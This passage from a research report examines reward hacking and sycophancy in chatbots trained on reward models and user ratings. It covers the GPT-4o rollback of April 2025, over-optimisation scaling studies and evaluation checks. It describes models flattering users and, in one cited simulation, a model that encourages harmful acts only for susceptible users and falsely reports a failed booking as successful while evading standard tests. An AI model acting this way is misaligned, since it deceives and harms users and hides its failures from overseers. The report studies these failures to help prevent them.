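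In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the conversations used as prompts. Language models imitate the style of earlier turns, so a chatbot trained on conversations full of emojis will write more of them. The team now cleans up the prompts as well.

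Another possible explanation is that the reward model favoured a trait that tends to come with emojis. Suppose it rewards a cheerful tone, half of the chatbot's replies are cheerful, and emojis appear in 60% of cheerful replies and 10% of others. Emojis then appear in 35% of all replies. If training makes 90% of replies cheerful, the share with emojis rises to 55%, even though the reward model's input contains no emojis.

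Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested this mechanism on headers, lists and length. In a small training step, the average amount of a feature changes by approximately

learning rate × covariance of the feature with the reward, among replies to the same prompt.

The covariance reflects everything that tends to accompany the feature. The researchers compared it with the average drop in reward when they deleted the feature from a reply and left the rest unchanged. Removing emojis before scoring makes that drop zero for emojis but may leave the covariance positive.

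They then altered reward models in controlled ways and forecast the effects before running reinforcement learning. Forecasts based on covariance explained 82% of the changes in the features after 200 steps, compared with 50% for forecasts based on the reward for each feature. The difference came mainly from length, which changed even when they had not altered the reward for it.

Meta's team could have tested the two explanations for the emojis by repeating its experiment with emojis removed from the prompts too. If the number of emojis still rose, imitation of earlier turns couldn't be the whole cause.

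### Why user reactions stayed out of reinforcement learning

The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback about a reply. It found only the models for continuing and thumbs-up reliable enough to use, and used them only as extra scores when selecting replies for the training data. It did not use them directly in reinforcement learning because their errors were too easy to exploit.

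Delayed feedback causes one error. If a character asks a useful clarifying question and then gives a good answer, users tend to react to the answer. The model learns that long answers get a thumbs-up and clarifying questions don't, even though the question may have made the answer possible.

Like the hearts in the Meta AI test, thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. Training on this signal rewards flattery. The team compares the result to the *sycophancy* (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

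The share of positive reactions also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can therefore predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply, a shortcut that was also possible for Meta's heart predictor. A reply can also make the conversation seem like a different kind, for example by turning a neutral chat romantic, so the reward could favour replies that steer users toward whichever kind gets more thumbs-up.

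Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's earlier mood.

The preference model also gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. As a result, when the team picked prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, it got four times too many from role-play and romance. The team switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score, a measure that does not depend on the overall level of the scores.

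In a small study, the models that predict whether users will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, and their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. Yet version 12 failed with users. Proxies can share an error, for example if they all score a cheerful style highly, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a single comparison with real engagement.

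### Reward models that aged within weeks

The team tested how well its reward models predicted annotators' choices in later batches of data. The table shows the models' accuracy on comparisons from annotators who had themselves chatted with the characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
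| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did little or no better than guessing on batches collected after its training data. It did somewhat better on comparisons from annotators who only read finished conversations, with accuracy of 55% to 62% on later batches and 72% to 74% on its newest training batch.

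Annotator disagreement can't explain the September model's 50.3% accuracy on the October batch in the table, because the reward model reached 64.4% once it had trained on data from that batch. Disagreement can still lower accuracy by making annotators' choices unpredictable. In a separate test with three annotators per pair, training raised a pointwise model's accuracy by at most about one point when each pair had a single, randomly chosen label, but by about four points on pairs where all three agreed.

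The changes between batches must therefore matter. The chatbot was changing, so later annotators compared different kinds of replies. The team thinks live chats shift more because each reply affects what comes next. It also suggests that each batch has its own pattern of preferences, in which case the reward models may have learned quirks of particular batches along with more general preferences.

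This is a serious problem for the win rate, which depends on the reward model's scores for a version that didn't exist when annotators made their choices. A reward model that is 64% accurate on old replies may be close to chance on new ones.

In an A/B test of two models that started from the same point, the one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on older prompts.

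### Over-optimisation curves in the laboratory

Version 12 is only one data point. To find the stage at which a rising reward stops helping, a developer would have to test many stages of the same training run on people, which is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treating its scores as the true rewards. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at every stage.

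They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new and original policies. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1) ÷ N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 10 for N = 60,000. The change in the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising well past the peak, so it can't be used to decide when to stop optimizing.

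The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of change in the policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

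These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments as the true score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that over-optimisation is worse when the reward model has less data or noisier labels. In some cases, even a little optimisation lowered the true score.

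Collecting more preference data helps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a limit on the achievable gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. When data are scarce, allowing the policy to change more can't raise this limit. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of the limit by only 37%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gain grew with √log M almost exactly as predicted (R² of 0.95 to 0.99).

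Fresh preference data can help more than their quantity suggests because they cover the replies the policy now writes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping all the old preference data and restarting the policy from its original state each round worked best. When training continued from the latest policy instead, a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover.

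Meta's team follows both of the practices that worked best in the simulation. It adds each new batch of preferences to the old ones and, by its account, starts each version again from Llama 3.1. This may partly explain why version 13 did so well right after version 12, though the simulation used a policy with only 410 million parameters.

A short trial isn't a reliable way to find the peak either, because a change that reduces reward hacking early in training can increase it later. Wang and colleagues also forecast how their altered reward models would affect the gap between the proxy score and a gold score from two stronger reward models. They ranked the alterations almost perfectly for the first 30 steps of training (Spearman correlation 0.94). By step 200, the order had reversed for the artificial alterations, although it held for three realistic upgrades of the reward model.

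All of these studies use a model's score as the ground truth. They measure how far a proxy departs from the labels it was trained to predict, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Meta's A/B tests capture both gaps together, with engagement as the measure of what people want. Version 12 is therefore more realistic than the laboratory curves but harder to explain, because either gap could be responsible.

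## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings as the reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Within two days, OpenAI had concluded that the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. MILABOT's crowd labels had been a poor guide to what users liked, but the ratings used for GPT-4o came from users themselves, and the users who tried the update before release reacted much as those ratings would suggest.

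### How an added reward can tip the balance

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is longer and describes the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal measures.

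An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. Its overall advantage is

−1 × weight of primary reward + 2 × weight of thumbs reward.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the advantage is −0.4, so training favours the honest reply. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the advantage to +0.2, so training favours the flattering reply, even though the scores from both reward models are unchanged.

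By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless alone can do damage together. If three changes each add 0.15 to the flattering reply's advantage, any one of them moves it from −0.4 to −0.25, and the honest reply still scores higher. All three together move it to +0.05, and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. It evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

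### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI is more certain about what it did than about why the model changed.

| Statement in the fuller account | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
| --- | --- |
| The update added a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | As a fact |
| Offline evaluations generally looked good | As a fact, without scores |
| Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model | As an indication, without figures |
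| Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | As a fact |
| The changes tipped the model into sycophancy when combined | As an "early assessment" |
| The changes weakened the primary reward | As a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | As likely |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI published no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much approval rose in the A/B test. Nor did it say how many people took part, how long the test ran or how much weight the new reward had. It also reports no comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct evidence about the cause.

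Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that the company's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked, but they don't give figures either.

User feedback also can't be the only source of the problem. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of teaching its models, so the April reward increased their role rather than introducing them. GPT-4o was already siding with users too often in November 2024, as experiments described below show. The new reward most likely strengthened an existing tendency, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

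### Choosing the version that users liked

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

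This procedure selected for user approval twice. Training favoured replies that users would rate highly, and the A/B test then picked the version that users liked best, much as best-of-N picks a reply. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. So, as with Meta's test of hearts, a rise in the rewarded reaction was little evidence that the reaction was a good goal.

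The daily return rate is more informative, because OpenAI didn't report training on it. A developer worried about fleeting approval might well use return visits as a check. This update would have passed, but people can come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

HH then had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff who know the Model Spec well talk with the model and judge its behavior. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the *Times* that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

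OpenAI had to weigh the impressions of a few experts against good evaluation scores and the apparent approval of users. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). This change quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

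### Why the test and the public reaction differed

After the release, people complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Those users aren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show that the A/B test results were wrong about users in general. Most people may have liked HH or noticed no change.

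Scale alone could produce this pattern. Suppose one user in 1,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain publicly. A test with 10,000 users would include ten such people, too few to affect the average. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would reach about 500,000 people who would complain.

Unlike test users, the public could also compare screenshots and see that the chatbot praised everyone. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant may take it as an assessment of the idea, but the compliment loses its value once they learn that others hear the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, suggest that preferences may shift in this way when sycophancy becomes visible, as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they haven't tested this.

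Finally, an A/B test compares a new version with an existing one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had posted that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

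The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of these conversations probably involved other versions, and the cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises. But after OpenAI rolled back HH, which had drawn public ridicule, GG remained the default for months, and it also flattered users, though more mildly.

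### A gap beyond the user score

MILABOT's labels failed early in the chain from crowd label to satisfaction, and better data from real users would have been a sensible remedy. GPT-4o's problem was at the last step, between the recorded rating and satisfaction. The thumbs ratings came from actual users in their own conversations, and approval apparently rose or held when OpenAI trained on them. The model failed by other standards, namely the Model Spec's guidance against sycophancy, the judgment of OpenAI's testers, and the later reactions of some users. More ratings of the same kind, or a more accurate model of them, wouldn't have helped, because training on even a perfect predictor of thumbs-ups would have made GPT-4o better at earning them, including by flattery.

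Whether this counts as over-optimisation therefore depends on the target. If the target was users' immediate approval, there is no sign that it fell. But the quality of the advice, or users' approval on reflection, could fall even as immediate approval rises.

### Do people prefer flattering replies?

Cheng and colleagues tested this with experiments on personal conflicts. Their 2025 preprint reports two, and the version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and 2,405 people took part in total.

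In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either a reply based on GPT-4o's, which took their side, or one that told them they were wrong. One experiment also varied the reply's tone (warm or neutral), and the other varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it.

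In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

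| Participant's answer | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 0.66 for quality and 0.33 to 0.88 for future use. A developer who looked only at quality ratings would have seen a modest improvement and missed a shift more than twice as large in how people viewed their own conduct. Participants' messages to the other person in the dispute also provide some evidence of an effect on behaviour. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared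 with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

Participants didn't seem to recognise the sycophancy. They described the AI as objective, fair or honest about equally often in both versions of the live chat. This is a serious obstacle to using ratings as a safeguard, because people can't mark a reply down for bias they don't notice.

The experiments, however, compared agreement with disapproval and had no balanced version in between because, the researchers explain, readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The results establish that people prefer support to criticism, but they can't show how much people prefer flattery to tactful, honest advice, a comparison closer to the choice OpenAI faced.

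The live chat is also weaker evidence that the sycophantic version gave worse advice. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody judged who was wrong in participants' own conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous. The disapproving version blamed every participant, though some may have had nothing to apologise for. All three experiments measured what people said straight after one exchange, not whether they returned to the AI or made peace with anyone.

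Cheng and colleagues also measured how common the behaviour was in 11 language models. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. Still, siding with about half of these writers doesn't give them much of an outside view. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update.

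### Approval before and after regret

A thumbs-up usually comes before the user has acted on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of what happens later in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. An automatic classifier flagged conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning that they might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner. In a larger sample of ordinary conversations, the severe forms occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

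Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that users had already adopted a false belief, but well below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Some of these users wrote that they instantly regretted the message or that "it wasn't me".

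The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. The contrast is still useful. A rating can reflect harm if the user discovers it before rating, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the conversation. The data also don't include regret that comes a week later, outside the chat.

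The study was observational, so the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply. People with personal problems may also rate more generously, although the pattern held across all the topics the team examined.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This fits OpenAI's idea that a broader reward can restrain what raw user approval would encourage, but the restraint was weak.

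### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than flattery. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users. Other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

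The model learned different tactics for different tasks. As a therapist, it encouraged users to take drugs or act violently if they wanted that encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly.

In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An A/B test could easily miss this. If the thumbs-up rate in a susceptible 2% rose from 50% to 100%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, which the developer would see as a small improvement.

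Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the harmful behavior either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety data hardly reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks but backfired in the booking task, where the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip.

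These results show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users do so. The researchers designed some simulated users to be susceptible. In the main version, the model's input showed that these users were gullible or dependent, although the result held without this information. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users, but the simulation weakens the case for using average approval or a general sycophancy test to rule that out.

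### The case for letting users decide

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. If the percentage refers to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be closer to 800,000. The small share is also weak evidence that the other users preferred the new model, since many people never change a default.

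These users can fairly ask why a company's idea of a good conversation should override theirs. OpenAI partly concedes this in its first account, saying that a single default can't suit 500 million people and promising more choice of personality. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may reflect users' genuine wish to defer to the AI, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. They warn that an AI can also disempower users by replacing their values with its own, however well meant.

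The developer is not a neutral judge either. Its goal of gaining users gives it reasons to call flattery friendliness, and it also has reasons to avoid lawsuits. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and shared a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

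The argument is strong when applied to tone. Someone who likes a chatty, affectionate chatbot knows what they are getting, and the preference mostly affects them. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that developers can respect this preference without causing the harm the study measured. Whether a reply endorsed participants' actions affected how far they felt in the right and wanted to make amends, but a warm tone made no significant difference.

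The argument is much weaker for approval of the advice itself. A person who asks whether they treated a friend badly usually wants to know the answer, and a thumbs-up for "you did nothing wrong" doesn't show that they would still approve if they knew the chatbot told almost everyone the same thing. The advice can also harm the friend, who doesn't get to rate it. Choosing a flattering personality from a menu also differs from what happened in April, when one group's ratings helped change the default for everyone and OpenAI didn't announce what had changed.

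### What OpenAI changed in its testing

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality and other behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert impressions more weight, to consider an opt-in trial phase, and to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

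According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, OpenAI had found by August 2025 that sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These large improvements came with complaints about coldness, so judging by user approval alone might have counted against them.

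OpenAI then extended its measurements to users in distress. In autumn 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law (2025), the company planned to define such problems, measure them, validate its approach, reduce the risks and repeat the process, but the plan left parents and mental health professionals with further questions.

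Sycophancy remains common in some kinds of conversation. Willison, a software developer who collects reports on the subject, quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average across all topics would hide the areas where it matters most. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, Губайловский describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing with the user.

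By 2026, OpenAI was drawing many of its tests from difficult real conversations. In September, it used requests from such conversations to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor and found the new model safer. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted on 6 August, also includes tests that use long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These tests check every reply, so they can catch a model that gradually gives in to the user. The card has no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally.

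Before the August release, as in April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust favorable results from real users over other signs of a problem. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. For emotional reliance, it rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, which OpenAI did not report as significant. When the company tried the model on real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on either subject. It released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

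This decision is easier to defend than the one in 2025. The online test counted bad replies instead of measuring whether users were pleased, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the error rates in those simulations don't apply to ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the self-harm test than the model ChatGPT had used in May. But a brief online trial may include few people in a self-harm crisis, and OpenAI gives neither the trial's size nor its margin of error, so "no increase" could mean that the model was safe with real users or that the trial was too small to tell.

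## How to check whether a proxy gain reaches users

When a proxy reward rises, a developer can run four checks before trusting the gain. The later checks cost more, so stopping at the first failure saves money.

| Check | Purpose | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare proxy gains with user outcomes, including for versions trained on the proxy | Find out whether the proxy picks the better version | Kinds of change that no earlier version made |
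| Score the new version with a second reward model built on separate data | Catch gains that come from the first model's errors | Errors that both models share |
| Reweight conversations recorded under the old policy | Estimate user scores without new users | Replies the old policy rarely or never gave |
| Run an A/B test on an outcome that was not the training signal | Measure the effect on real users | Missing ratings and slow effects |

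### Measure agreement at the level of the decision

A proxy that predicts single ratings poorly can still work well for comparing chatbot versions, because averaging reduces noise. Developers should therefore test a proxy on the decision it will guide, such as picking a reply or choosing a version to release.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) measured agreement at several levels on the same data. They collected 909 conversations in which paid workers used nine language models as mathematics tutors or writing assistants and rated them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated each worker, using a profile of their habits, and rated the resulting conversations. The table shows how well its ratings matched the workers'. The middle row averages the ratings for each model at one difficulty level or on one type of document.

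| Level | Tutoring, rank correlation | Writing, rank correlation | Writing, Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Nine whole models | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Agreement on tutoring rises with each level, as expected. On writing, the Pearson correlation across whole models is 0.93, but the rank correlation is only 0.37. The workers rated all the models about equally except two from the Phi-3 family, and GPT-4o's ratings evidently separated those two from the rest without ranking the other seven well.

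A few outlying models can produce a high Pearson correlation by themselves, which was also a concern with the 0.95 in Meta's back-test. Suppose two models score two points below the other seven on both the proxy and the user ratings, and the seven differ only by noise that is independent between the two measures and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation across all nine is about 0.95, even though the proxy ranks the seven at random. A developer should therefore look at the individual models' scores as well as the correlation.

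Release decisions usually compare versions of similar quality. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested an automatic evaluation of customer-service agents in which one language model plays the customer and another scores the transcript. Across 25 agents, the evaluation's ranking correlated at 0.94 with how often each agent completed its tasks. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the evaluation ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. Among the better half of the agents, 55% of pairs were this close.

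The 31% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 50%. Some of it comes from noise in the success rates, which can put two nearly equal agents in the wrong order. But a developer choosing between two good versions should still expect an error rate closer to 31% than to the lower rate that a correlation of 0.94 suggests.

The most direct method is to calculate from past A/B tests how much each new version changed the proxy and the user outcome relative to its control. The developer can then count how often the two changes had the same sign, with a separate count for differences as small as the one being considered. Few developers have enough tests to do this precisely. With ten versions, the true correlation between the two changes must be about 0.79 for a significance test to detect it 80% of the time.

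### Repeat the check on versions trained against the proxy

None of the versions in Meta's back-test had been trained on hearts. A developer who plans to train on a proxy needs to repeat the comparison with versions trained on it, preferably at several strengths.

If the proxy and the target rise in a fixed proportion, as in the simple case described at the start of this report, best-of-N gives a testable prediction. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 raises the proxy's gain by 72%, so it should also raise the gain in user scores by 72%. If best-of-4 gains 0.10 stars, best-of-16 should gain about 0.17. A gain of 0.05 would suggest that stronger selection had begun to favour replies that the proxy overrates, but distinguishing 0.05 from 0.17 would take thousands of ratings per version.

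This check covers only the strengths and kinds of training that the developer tried. It also goes out of date, as Meta's reward models did within weeks. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating such an audit whenever the system changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. They also tried correcting their automatic scores with adjustments fitted to other agents or customer types, but the adjustments didn't carry over to new cases.

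### Compare with a second reward model

If a chatbot has learned to exploit one reward model's errors, its score should rise less on a second reward model with different errors. The developer trains the second model on different people's labels or different conversations, and uses it only to score the finished chatbot.

The size of the second model's gain is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the two models agree. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, choosing the best of N replies with the first model raises the second model's score by

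c × m standard deviations,

where c is the correlation between the two models' scores across candidate replies and m is the average highest score, 1.77 for N = 16. Suppose each model correlates at 0.4 with what users want. If their errors are unrelated, c is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the second model's score rises by 0.28 standard deviations. If both overrate cheerful replies, c might be 0.6, and the score would rise by 1.06. The users' gain is 0.71 standard deviations either way.

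A second score that doesn't rise is therefore a clear warning, but a large rise may only mean that the two models share errors. The developer can test for this by comparing c with the product of the models' correlations with user ratings. If c is much higher, much of the models' agreement is unrelated to those ratings.

When a second reward model is used to check the first, training it on separate data matters more than giving it a different design. Nie and colleagues calculated win rates with both a pointwise and a pairwise model, but trained both on the same annotators' preferences. Their comparison of user traffic with internal traffic came closer to using separate sources, and they later treated a gap between the two as a warning sign. They also tracked simple features, such as length, formatting and stock phrases, in the replies that annotators or the reward model preferred, and checked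 them again after each stage of training. This can reveal a shared preference for a particular style, but only if someone measures the relevant feature.

When the second scorer is a general language model, it should come from a different developer than the chatbot. Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges favoured agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

### When simulated users and model judges are good enough

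Simulated users could replace much of the human testing in these checks if they predicted real people's ratings well. The studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simulated users can rank clearly different models but are poor at predicting what a particular person will think.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with people and with simulations of those people. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, talked with four anonymous models about subjects they chose and ranked the models. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their survey answers and their own descriptions of their values. Estimates of the models' overall strength from the simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 with estimates from the human rankings. But with only four models, a random ranking would match the human order one time in 24.

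The simulation identified a participant's favourite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 40% when it read the participant's real conversations instead of holding its own. Participants' own ratings and rankings didn't always agree either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time.

The simulated users' strong bias toward whichever model came first partly explains why the group and individual results differ. They ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%, while people chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it still distorted many individual rankings. A developer who always listed the new version first would see a large false gain.

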